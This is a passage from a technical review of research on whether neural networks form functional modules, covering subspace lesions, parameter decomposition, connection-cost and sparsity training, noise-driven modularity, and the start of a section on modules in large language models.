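Researchers who search for clusters of neurons assume that a module consists of whole neurons. Saha and colleagues argue that this assumption makes many networks look less modular than they are. Even if every neuron contributes to several functions, each function may depend on its own combinations of neurons, as in the rotated copying network. Each combination is a direction in the network's activity, and a set of directions spans a *subspace*. Saha and colleagues propose looking for modules among subspaces and testing them with lesions.

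### A network that seemed to have no modules

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 20 tasks, mostly taken from animal experiments on memory and decision making. Many networks developed clusters of neurons that were active in the same few tasks, and lesions showed that some clusters were specialized for particular groups of tasks.

Whether clusters formed depended mainly on the function σ at each neuron. More than 80 per cent of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of the networks with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or a rectified version of it had only two, the fewest the clustering algorithm allowed. Yang and colleagues could not explain the difference. They pointed out that linearly mixing a clustered network's activity would hide its clusters, but its tasks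 would still be built from the same reusable parts. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, later suggested that such networks have functional structure that does not align with single neurons.

Saha and colleagues tested this idea on new networks that learned 11 of the tasks. They concentrated on two tasks with little in common. In "Anti", the network has to point away from a stimulus. In "DM1", it has to point towards the stronger of two stimuli. For each neuron, they compared how much its activity varied in the two tasks:

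(variance in Anti − variance in DM1) / (variance in Anti + variance in DM1)

The result is 1 for a neuron that varies only in Anti, −1 for one that varies only in DM1, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. A neuron counted as specialized if the result was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning its variance in one task was more than three times its variance in the other. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of the neurons were specialized, compared with only 30 per cent in the tanh networks.

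However, the two studies used different kinds of tanh network. None of Yang and colleagues' simple recurrent tanh networks learned all 20 tasks, so their tanh results come from gated networks. Saha and colleagues used simple recurrent networks, which had fewer tasks to learn and reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on all of them.

### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Let h be the list of a layer's activities. Saha and colleagues multiply it by a matrix Q to get a new list, z = Qh, and divide z into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B, and a residual block for everything else. They allow Q three degrees of freedom:

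- **Unit level.** Q only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- **Orthogonal level.** Q can rotate the activity, so each block is a subspace at right angles to the others.
- **Linear level.** Q can be any invertible matrix within a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions. The subspaces can meet at any angle.

Each level includes the one before it, because reordering neurons is a special case of a rotation and a rotation is a special case of an invertible map.

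A small example shows why a rotation may not be enough. Suppose two neurons carry the quantities a and b as

h₁ = a + 0.707b
h₂ = 0.707b

The directions for a and b are (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), which are 45 degrees apart. A rotation keeps its axes at right angles, so it cannot produce one number that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. A general linear map can, because a = h₁ − h₂ and b = 1.41h₂.

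The limit on stretching uses the *condition number*, the largest factor by which the map stretches any direction divided by the smallest. It is 1 for a rotation and 2.4 for the map in this example. If the two directions were 1 degree apart, separating them would need a condition number of about 115, and the map would turn tiny changes in activity into large changes in a and b. Without a limit, a map could separate two functions by magnifying differences too small to affect what the network does.

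### Learning a subspace and lesioning it

For the recurrent networks, the procedure has four steps:

1. Record the network's activity while it performs both tasks.
2. Train Q together with two linear readouts, so that one readout can produce the answers to task A from block A alone and the other can produce the answers to task B from block B alone.
3. Run the network on new trials. At every time step, calculate z, set block A to zero, convert the result back into neural activity with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue.
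4. Repeat the lesion with block B.

Saha and colleagues score the double dissociation with an index:

index = (smaller of the two intended falls in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended falls)

They set negative results to zero. They use the smaller intended fall and the larger unintended one, so a single strong lesion cannot produce a high score.

They also applied the method to a task that Valerio Mante and colleagues introduced in 2013. The network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal that specifies which of the two to judge. Ten tanh networks gave these average accuracies:

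| Lesion | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual subspace | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended falls are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended falls are 3.6 and 2.6. The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28. This result is stronger than it looks because the highest index to expect is about 0.37. Guessing is right half the time, so a lesion that reduced the network to guessing would lower accuracy by only 37 points.

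These results appeared only with a linear map. With rotations or sets of neurons, the index stayed near zero for every subspace size Saha and colleagues tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions.

### What the tanh networks contained

For Anti and DM1, the tanh networks had an index of 0.00 when Saha and colleagues assigned neurons to tasks by variance, and 0.08 when they searched for a better assignment. Rotations raised the index to 0.37 and linear maps raised it to 0.47. The softplus networks had an index between 0.59 and 0.73 at every level.

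A tanh network can therefore contain parts that a lesion can disable separately, even though no set of neurons forms such a part. But the separation is weaker than in the softplus networks, where even whole neurons scored higher than the best linear map did in the tanh networks.

In the softplus networks, linear maps scored slightly lower than rotations (0.70 against 0.73). Every rotation is also a permitted linear map, so the search evidently does not always find the best map. A low index could therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the network has no modules.

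### Did the method find the modules or create them?

The researchers supplied the labels for the two functions, and giving the map more freedom can only raise the best achievable score. The rise from 0.00 to 0.47 could therefore reflect the map's freedom more than the network's organization. Saha and colleagues also made choices that favoured a high score. During training, they regularly estimated how selectively each map's lesions would harm the tasks, and kept the map with the best estimate. The linear scores of 0.70 and 0.47 are also the highest from all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tested.

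The best evidence that the freedom of the map is not enough to create modules comes from pairs of tasks that share a computation. One pair was DM1 and a version with a delay between the stimuli, and another was DM1 and a version in which the network has to ignore some of its inputs. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. If the freedom of the map were enough, these pairs should have separated too.

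Each task has its own input indicating which task to perform, so a lesion might merely block that signal. The same comparison is evidence against this explanation, because the related tasks also have separate inputs, yet lesions could not separate those tasks.

On the motion and colour task, Saha and colleagues replaced each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched activity by the same amounts in different directions. The average index fell from 0.26 to 0.0009, and it was 0.010 when they trained maps on shuffled answers. The dissociation therefore depends on a real relationship between the network's activity and the two functions.

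Lesioning the residual subspace lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both motion and colour, so both functions also rely on activity outside their own subspaces. Saha and colleagues describe this activity as shared or redundant.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

For image and language models, Saha and colleagues trained Q on pairs of examples. They combined 800 photographs with 800 artistic styles, then trained one block to give similar values to images of the same scene in different styles, and the other to give similar values to images of different scenes in the same style. For language, the pairs were either paraphrases, which share a meaning, or sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words.

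They tested the blocks by retrieval. For a new image, for example, they found the nearest neighbour in each subspace and checked whether that neighbour showed the same scene. The table gives the correct subspace's advantage in accuracy over the wrong one, as a share of the correct subspace's accuracy. A value of 0 means both subspaces do equally well, and 1 means the wrong subspace never succeeds. Swin-Base is an image model, and GPT-2 XL is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

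| Type of map | Swin-Base: content | Swin-Base: style | GPT-2 XL: syntax | GPT-2 XL: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered neurons | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Sets of neurons barely separate the functions, but linear maps separate most of them well. The exception is content in Swin-Base, where an advantage of 0.31 means that the style subspace still found the right scene 69 per cent as often as the content subspace did. Most other image models gave similar results, but the ResNets showed little separation with any map.

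The abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments measure what information each subspace contains, not how the model behaves without it. This difference matters in the motion and colour task, where Saha and colleagues found single directions from which they could predict the strength of the motion or colour evidence well, yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They identify the missing experiment as removing the content subspace from an image model and testing whether the model can still judge textures but not recognize objects.

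The content block is also trained to ignore style, so retrieval tests whether this separation carries over to new images. Random labels produced almost no separation. The method also failed to separate two overlapping properties, the exact content of an image and the digit it showed. Saha and colleagues did not apply the method to untrained image models. Doing so would show how much of the separation comes from the images rather than from learning. The failure of the ResNets suggests that the images alone don't guarantee separation.

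In a further test on Swin-Base, some linear maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. In the two-neuron example, that would mean separating directions about 0.01 degrees apart. Saha and colleagues report good separation across a wide range of condition numbers, so extreme stretching probably doesn't explain it. But lesions would better test whether the model uses such small differences.

### Is this the same as superposition?

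*Superposition* means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use a standard toy example in which a network squeezes five inputs through two hidden neurons and then reconstructs them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction that represents one input. After training, the five directions often form a regular pentagon. They interfere with one another, but when only a few inputs are active at a time, the bias and the ReLU remove most of the interference, so the network can still reconstruct its inputs fairly well.

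Superposition concerns how many features share a space, whereas Saha and colleagues ask whether lesions can separate two computations. The rotated copying network has mixed neurons but no superposition, because it carries two quantities in two dimensions, and a rotation separates them perfectly. The pentagon has five features in only two dimensions, so no invertible map can give each feature its own dimension. Looking at subspaces can reveal modules that are not visible in individual neurons, but it cannot find more separate modules than the layer has dimensions.

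### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

The pentagon network's weights still have five distinct parts. When only the third input is active, the network would give almost the same output if every column of W except the third were zero. W is the sum of five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere, and each matrix handles one input.

*Parameter decomposition* looks for such parts without being told what the sub-tasks are. Braun and colleagues write all of a network's weights as a sum of components and train the components to meet three conditions:

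- **Faithfulness.** The components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality.** For any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity.** Each component involves as few layers and as few independent directions as possible.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's parameters into components, each of which can include parts of many neurons in several layers. The method uses gradients to estimate each component's influence on the output. It then runs the network with only the most influential components and trains them to match the original output.

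In the pentagon network, the method recovered all five columns. Their directions were almost exactly right, with an average cosine of 0.998, but they were about 11 per cent too short. Standard matrix factorizations such as singular value decomposition could have found at most two components. Another network had to calculate x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs with only 50 hidden neurons. The method found a component for each of the 100 calculations, although some components also did part of a second calculation.

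These successes depend on different examples using different parts of the network. If all five inputs to the pentagon network were always active, every example would need all of W, and minimality would not favor separating the columns.

### Random lesions as a training objective

The attribution-based method needs a lot of memory because every component is as large as the whole network. It also requires the researcher to guess how many components an input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) avoid both problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They divide each weight matrix into *subcomponents* of the form uvᵀ, each of which reads one direction of activity, v, and writes to one direction, u. A small trained network then gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input.

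The importance determines how severely a lesion may damage the subcomponent. At each training step, the program multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. If g = 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g = 0, the program may remove any fraction of it, and the output should not change. The training loss is

loss = weight error + β₁ × output error + β₂ × output error with one layer lesioned at a time + β₃ × sum of gᵖ

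The weight error measures how far the sum of the subcomponents is from the original weights. The output errors measure how much the random lesions change the network's output. The last term pushes each g towards zero, so a subcomponent should keep a high importance only if lesioning it would change the output. The β values set the balance between the terms, and p sets the shape of the penalty.

Partial and random lesions are a stricter test than removing all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unnecessary, but removing only one changes the output by 5. Random lesions can remove one without the other, which shows that both matter. The method recovered the known parts of all the toy networks from the attribution-based work, and of two harder ones on which the older method did poorly.

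Local Loss Landscape Decomposition also looks for directions in the weights that the network uses for only some inputs. It finds them by reconstructing gradients rather than the weights themselves (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

### From toy networks to a small language model

In 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, applied a stronger version of the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Besides using random lesions, this version searches for the combination of permitted lesions that damages the output most. It also penalizes subcomponents that are important on many inputs, to make them less likely to combine unrelated functions.

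The result had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 needed at each position in a text. Many had a recognizable role, such as responding to the word "it". In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, subcomponents were usually spread over several attention heads. One subcomponent helped several heads attend to recent words. Removing it sharply reduced that attention, while removing most others had very little effect. A search for modules that treated each head as a unit would have divided this function among several heads.

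Some evidence suggests that these parts exist in the network and are not artifacts of the method. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, an alternative method that approximates a layer's computation with a new set of features, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

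The decomposition is far from exact, though. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the subcomponents marked as important, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. A longer search for harmful lesions found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal changed the output drastically. The researchers think robustness to every possible lesion would be too strict a requirement, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

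They also edited the model by changing the output direction of a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a conventional small add-on to the weights, trained on 947 examples, did the same with fewer side effects. They had chosen this task because few subcomponents seemed to be involved.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes the method of Bushnaq and colleagues as the state of the art and proposes a more scalable one that links the parts of the weights to features in the network's activity.

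A subcomponent is usually much smaller than a module for a whole sub-task. Bushnaq and colleagues traced a circuit of 162 subcomponents for one prediction of a closing angle bracket. A less strict test gave a circuit of 14 for the same kind of prediction, but that circuit failed when they lesioned the other subcomponents in the most harmful way. They have a method for grouping subcomponents into larger components, but they rarely used it and did not tune it carefully.

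## What makes a network become modular during training?

Many different networks can fit the same data equally well, and few of them are modular. The rotated copying network makes no more errors than the version with two separate strands, so training that depends only on errors doesn't favour either. To get modules, researchers add a pressure, something that makes a modular network score better than an equally accurate non-modular one. Some pressures act on the length or number of connections and others on the neurons' activity, and they don't all produce the same kind of module.

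### Evolved networks

Two early studies of what makes networks modular used simulated evolution, in which a program randomly changes a population of networks and keeps the ones that perform best. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, repeatedly switched between goals that were themselves modular. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, selected networks for low connection costs. Shi and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that such pressures promote modular networks.

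Changing goals can favour modules because a modular network needs fewer changes to adapt. Suppose a network has to combine two intermediate results with AND, and later has to combine the same results with OR. If it computes each result in a separate part, only the last step has to change, whereas a network that mixes the two computations may have to change throughout. A penalty on connections favours modules even when the goal stays fixed, because every unnecessary link between parts worsens the network's score.

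### Penalizing long connections

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu and colleagues brought the connection cost into gradient descent. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), minimizes

loss = prediction error + λ × (connection cost + bias cost)

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. For the formula tasks, λ was raised tenfold for the middle half of training and then lowered again. A second number, A, sets how much horizontal distance adds to a connection's length. With A = 0, every connection has the same length, and the penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty on the sum of the weights' magnitudes. Comparing BIMT with L1 therefore shows what distance and swapping add to sparsity alone.

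Gradient descent changes weights only a little at a time. To move a useful neuron across a layer, it would have to shrink the neuron's connections in one place while growing a copy in another, and the steps in between could raise the loss. Training can therefore get stuck with long connections. Swapping neurons helps because it makes the whole move at once. BIMT tries swaps every 200 training steps.

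Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a network with the outputs x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. The full method gave the simplest diagram, with two parallel modules. Its error was slightly higher than without any penalty but lower than with L1 alone. When they removed the smallest weights, the full method and the version without swapping kept the error low with the fewest remaining weights. Swapping therefore made the network easier to read in this test, but not clearly sparser.

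The formula tasks had known structures of three kinds:

- **Independent outputs.** One output was x₂² + sin(πx₄) and the other was (x₁ + x₃)³. The network split into two unconnected modules, one for each output.
- **Shared features.** The outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². One hidden layer kept only three active neurons, which corresponded to the three squares.
- **An intermediate result.** The output was the square root of (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)². One layer kept a single active neuron, whose activity closely followed the sum inside the root.

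These modules match how each function decomposes, so BIMT aligned the wiring with the function in these cases. Liu and colleagues say performance fell modestly or not at all. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, and on three other classification tasks it stayed at 100 per cent. On the formula tasks, errors remained small in absolute terms but rose by about 28 per cent on the first, nearly eightfold on the second and elevenfold on the third.

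### Visible modules that need each other

In another task, the network had to add two numbers modulo 59, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. The trained network contained three parallel modules, visible in the drawing. Removing one of them reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the module.

Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters whose majority corrects individual errors, but the figures don't fit a simple majority vote. If each module usually found the right answer alone, the two left after removing the third would usually agree, and accuracy would stay high. More likely, each module provides partial evidence and the network needs all three to single out one answer from 59. Two modules still do much better than guessing, which would be right 1.7 per cent of the time. The modules are separate in the wiring, but none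 does a job that the network can lose while keeping its other abilities.

The details of these modules also depend on chance. Adding random noise of about one millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the wiring between the second hidden layer and the output, though the modules stayed mostly in the same positions. The number of modules varied with the random seed and was usually odd.

A tidy drawing of a network can also lead to the wrong explanation. When a network learned to combine reorderings of four objects, only nine of the neurons that represented the reorderings stayed active. That matches the number of entries in the 3 × 3 matrices mathematicians can use to represent these reorderings, but the network did not seem to have found this standard representation. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear map between the two, the best fit left 56 per cent of the squared size of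 the network's representation unexplained.

### Does BIMT help automated methods find circuits?

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether BIMT makes a network easier to analyse by program as well as by eye. The program searched MLPs trained on MNIST for the neurons that detect circles or straight lines. For circles, it ran the network on an 8 and on a 3, copied one neuron's activity from the first run into the second, and measured how far this moved the output towards that for the 8. The neurons that moved the output furthest formed the circuit.

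The table gives the average gap between the circuit's outputs and the original network's, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Smaller gaps are better.

| Training | Circles | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 |
| L1 and swapping | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 |

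Most of the improvement comes from L1 alone. BIMT clearly improves on L1 for circles, but for straight lines the difference is well within the margin of error. Even the large gap between the first two rows is hard to interpret, because the score is in the units of the network's raw outputs. A penalty that shrinks the weights may also shrink the outputs, which would lower the score without improving the circuit. On images of 3s and 8s, the circle circuit's accuracy was only slightly higher with BIMT (97.0 per cent) than with L1 (96.1 per cent).

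The search was only about 2 per cent faster with BIMT than with no penalty. Training with swaps took much longer and needed almost one and a half times as much memory. BIMT also left the sparsest circuits, but Nainani notes that sparse networks produce sparse circuits anyway. This evaluation therefore supports sparsity more strongly than modularity.

### Growing modules on a grid

*Growing Brains* used BIMT to train a recurrent network on the 20 memory and decision tasks of Yang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues placed 400 hidden neurons on a square grid and applied an L1 penalty to all the weights and an extra penalty to long connections between the neurons. About 100 neurons remained important after training, mostly in the middle of the grid. When the researchers grouped these neurons by activity, the groups formed patches on the grid.

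They measured the patches by the share of isolated neurons, which have no neighbour from their own group among the eight surrounding positions, and by the average size of a group on the grid. They then shuffled the important neurons' positions 10,000 times for comparison. With BIMT, both measures were far lower than in the shuffled networks, but with L1 or no penalty they were about the same.

This comparison doesn't show that the L1 network lacked clusters in its wiring. L1 ignores position, so the neurons stay where they started, and any clusters would be scattered across the grid. A fairer comparison would rearrange the L1 network's neurons after training to shorten its connections, as auto_swap does, before measuring the patches.

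On the grid, BIMT needed fewer active neurons and less wiring than L1 for the same error. The reduction in neurons is more informative than the reduction in wiring, which is unsurprising because only BIMT penalizes length. But the reduction in neurons did not appear when the hidden neurons were arranged in a line. There, BIMT and L1 had similar trade-offs between error and sparsity, both on the 20 tasks and on a harder set of 84. So BIMT gave the network a spatial layout with a trade-off little or no worse than L1's.

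### Does function or wiring become modular first?

Liu and colleagues conclude that functional and anatomical clusters emerge together, but they measured only networks that had finished training. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization* (Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025) tracks both kinds of cluster during training. Tomoda and colleagues divided a recurrent network of 40 neurons into two halves and penalized the *mutual information* between them, which measures how much can be learned about the activity of one half from the activity of the other. A second network estimated the mutual information during training. The task was to remember two independent bits, so each half could specialize in one.

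All 20 networks learned the task, with or without the penalty. The penalty raised the modularity score Q from −0.02 to 0.30 when Q was calculated from correlations between the neurons' activities. When Q was calculated from the weights, it averaged only 0.11 and stayed below 0.1 in 10 of the 20 runs. In the failed run that Tomoda and colleagues examined, one half of the network did nearly all the computation and the other produced mostly noise. This satisfies the penalty because noise in one half carries no information about the other half.

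In the ten successful runs, functional modularity rose quickly in the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, while modularity in the weights rose more slowly. Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialization probably drives the change in wiring. But their penalty acts directly on activity, so activity would probably change first. A penalty on the wiring might produce the opposite order.

In a second task, the network had to separate two mixed chaotic signals. Functional modularity was about 0.38 with or without an L2 penalty on the weights, while modularity in the weights was 0.088 with the penalty and 0.013 without it. An L2 penalty can evidently strengthen a division that another pressure has started.

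### Using fewer connections

A penalty can also discourage connections without giving the neurons positions or groups. Shi and colleagues tested this on the MLPs that calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same inputs. For each influential weight, they worked out the share p of its total influence that falls on each of the five formulas, and calculated

z = (sum of p² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

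A weight that affects only one formula has z = 1, and one that affects all five equally has z = 0. A weight that affects two formulas equally has z = (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.375. A layer's specialization is the average z of its influential weights, with the more influential ones counting for more.

Shi and colleagues trained 30 networks at each strength of L1 penalty. These are the median scores at the end of training for the weights leading into the third and last hidden layer:

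| Strength of L1 penalty | Specialization |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

A weight scores 0.28 if its influence is spread over two to three formulas, and 0.88 if about 95 per cent of its influence is on one formula. At strength 5, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.88 between 1,000 and 5,000 passes through the training data, so the specialization developed gradually. The first hidden layer remained much less specialized.

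Shi and colleagues suggest that later layers specialize more because earlier processing makes the formulas easier to separate. A simpler explanation may be that each formula has its own outputs, and L1 removes many of the connections to them. If a neuron in the last hidden layer stays connected only to the outputs for ab, the weights feeding that neuron can affect only ab.

The form of the penalty also affects how modular the network becomes. With L1 or a penalty based on the square roots of the weights' magnitudes, the selected sets of weights were small and computed their own formulas well. With L2 at the same strength, the sets were larger, computed their formulas less well, and were less specialized in the deeper layers. L2 shrinks weights but rarely brings them to zero, so many weak connections remain between the parts of the network that compute different formulas.

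The recombination of parts described earlier is weaker evidence that the penalty creates modules. The researchers also computed a(a + b) by a second route, using the weights for a + b to add a² and ab, and this worked almost as well as the first. But recombination also worked in networks trained without a penalty, though it needed much larger sets of weights, so the penalty made the reusable parts smaller but wasn't necessary for reuse. The researchers measured accuracy relative to each full network, so these results don't show how much the penalty itself reduced accuracy.

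### Transformers with almost no weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied a much stricter limit to small language models trained to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

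They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained an on/off mask over neurons and other small components, and froze every component outside the mask at its average activity. At the same task accuracy, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

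The quotation-mark circuit had only nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head carried the answer to the end of the string. Its four main components had 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which this task used nine, so a small circuit can have many outside links. Showing that two such circuits are functional modules would also require a double dissociation.

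Gao and colleagues found that making a model of a given size sparser made its circuits easier to interpret but its predictions worse. Using a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights improved both. They struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they consider sparse models too inefficient to compete with the best ordinary ones.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have roles that a person can explain. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights did in weight-sparse models, including one from Gao and colleagues, but not in ordinary models. A weight with a clear role is still not a module, and one weight can take part in several circuits.

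### Noise that grows with activity

Noise can push a network toward modularity even without a penalty on the weights. Qian and colleagues took the idea partly from earlier research on evolved networks of logic gates, which became modular when they had to work despite random bit errors. In a non-modular network, an input that is irrelevant to an output can still reach it along several paths whose contributions cancel. Noise along those paths disrupts the cancellation and adds error. A modular network avoids this error because it has no paths from irrelevant inputs to the output.

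Whether this favours modules depends on how the noise grows with a neuron's activity h. Qian and colleagues gave the noise a variance of σ²|h|^α. With α = 0 all neurons have equal noise, and with larger α the more active neurons have more. For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an average error of

σ² × sum of (outgoing weight² × |h|^α)

over all the outgoing connections of the hidden neurons.

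If α = 0, this is an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights, which is the same for the copying network and its 45-degree rotation. In both networks, the squares of each hidden neuron's outgoing weights add up to 1, so the sum over the two hidden neurons is 2.

When α = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the hidden neurons in the unrotated version have activities 1 and 0, which sum to 1. In the rotated version, both have magnitude 0.707, so the sum is 1.41 and the separate strands have the lower sum. With α = 2, the activities are squared before they are added, and the sum is 1 in both versions. The advantage at α = 1 also depends on the inputs, since it reverses when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Qian and colleagues found that a linear network became modular with α = 1 when only one input was active at a time.

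In nonlinear networks, both α = 1 and α = 2 produced four clusters for the four unrelated functions without such restricted inputs. The researchers can explain only approximately why nonlinearity helps. Activation functions that level off, such as tanh, gave less modular wiring than ReLU. Yang and colleagues similarly found fewer clusters of neurons in tanh networks.

### A penalty that replaces the noise

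Qian and colleagues also turned the formula for the extra error into a penalty and trained networks with it instead of noise. This produced modular wiring, while L2 regularization did not. Penalizing activity alone also worked, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. Dropout produced modular wiring too, because switching off a neuron at random disturbs the network more when the neuron is more active. This fits Filan and colleagues' finding that networks trained with dropout on MNIST were always more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves.

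The result for L1 is harder to interpret. In a linear network that copied its inputs, L1 gave sparse wiring that Qian and colleagues classify as non-modular. However, the wiring with the smallest possible L1 penalty would give each input its own separate path. They look for groups of hidden neurons with similar sources, and they found that very sparse wiring made the results of this method unstable in deeper networks. Some of the disagreement with Shi and colleagues may therefore come from what each study measured, since a weight can serve a single formula even if the neurons form no recognizable clusters.

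The new penalty also produced modules on tasks that were only partly modular. In one version, the network had to mix two of the four inputs before applying the functions, and the trained network mixed them only in the first layer. In another, it had to mix two of the results afterwards, and it did so only in the last layer. In both cases, the other layers kept four separate groups.

In small networks, stronger noise made the wiring more modular but raised the test error, even with the noise switched off during testing. With the penalty, the number of training examples needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs several examples close together in every part of the input space. If "close" means within a tenth of each input's range, there are 10⁴ such parts with four inputs and 10⁸ with eight.

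If a network's wiring is modular from the start, training doesn't have to find a modular structure. Qian and colleagues trained networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using data from only two opposite quarters of a circle. Networks with a separate first part for each input were usually almost as accurate in the other two quarters as in the training quarters, while fully connected networks did much worse there. Two or three of the 20 modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training data but was wrong elsewhere.

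### Making groups of neurons compete

Rossigneux and Haroun made the four blocks of their image classifier compete, so that only the most active block passed on its output for each image. They added two terms to the loss, neither of which uses the image's class. One rewards a clear winner for each image, and the other rewards even use of the blocks across many images. Without the second term, a block that won early by chance would get more training, win more often and eventually dominate.

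Accuracy on a 100-class dataset was 57.8 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent for ordinary networks. Images from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, used the same block about three times as often as expected by chance. Lesions of the first layer tested, described earlier, were hardly more selective than in an ordinary network. The evidence was stronger in the next layer, where removing a block lowered accuracy on its own classes by 18.2 percentage points more than on the others, compared with 6.8 points in the ordinary network.

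Using 16 blocks instead of 4 roughly doubled the information that the choice of block gives about the class, from 0.64 to 1.30. Rossigneux and Haroun interpret this as finer specialization, but the maximum possible value also doubled, so the share of that maximum hardly changed, from 46 to 47 per cent. Accuracy fell by about one point.

The competition changes how blocks work together as well as what each one does. In one network with competition in two layers, accuracy was 59.4 per cent with one active block per layer but only 36.2 per cent with all blocks active, because each block had learned to work without the others in its layer. The method does not restrict the weights between layers, so the blocks are modules in how they are used, but not necessarily clusters in the wiring.

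### What this means for ordinary networks

Most of these pressures are missing from ordinary training. The goal normally stays the same, long connections aren't penalised, nothing keeps most weights at zero, and groups of neurons don't compete. L2, the most common penalty, doesn't favour modules by itself. Dropout is an exception, but even the networks that Filan and colleagues trained with dropout had only weakly separated clusters.

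Training a network to be modular can show that a modular solution exists and roughly what is lost by using it, but not that ordinary training finds such solutions. The comparison networks, trained without added pressures, are better evidence about ordinary training, and they were mostly less modular on these tasks. Those trained on four unrelated functions formed no clusters, those trained on the arithmetic formulas had a specialization score of 0.28, and the blocks in those trained on images carried little information about an image's class. All of these networks are small, and several of the tasks are artificial.

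Gao and colleagues have tried to connect their sparse models to ordinary ones. They train a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between its activity and that of an existing model. The bridges allow layers of the two models to be mixed. They describe the results as preliminary.

One sparse model decided how to close a nested list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Longer lists should dilute this average, and the model made mistakes on them, as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method. But two models can fail on the same inputs for different reasons, and a shared method would not mean that the ordinary models keep it in a separate module.

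## Do large language models have functional modules?

Ordinary language models train without most of the pressures that make small networks modular, but different kinds of task still seem to depend on partly different neurons. The broadest evidence comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), by Pengrui Han, Jacob Andreas, Evelina Fedorenko and Andrea Gregor de Varda. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains:

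- **Language** (8 tasks), mostly grammar, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands".
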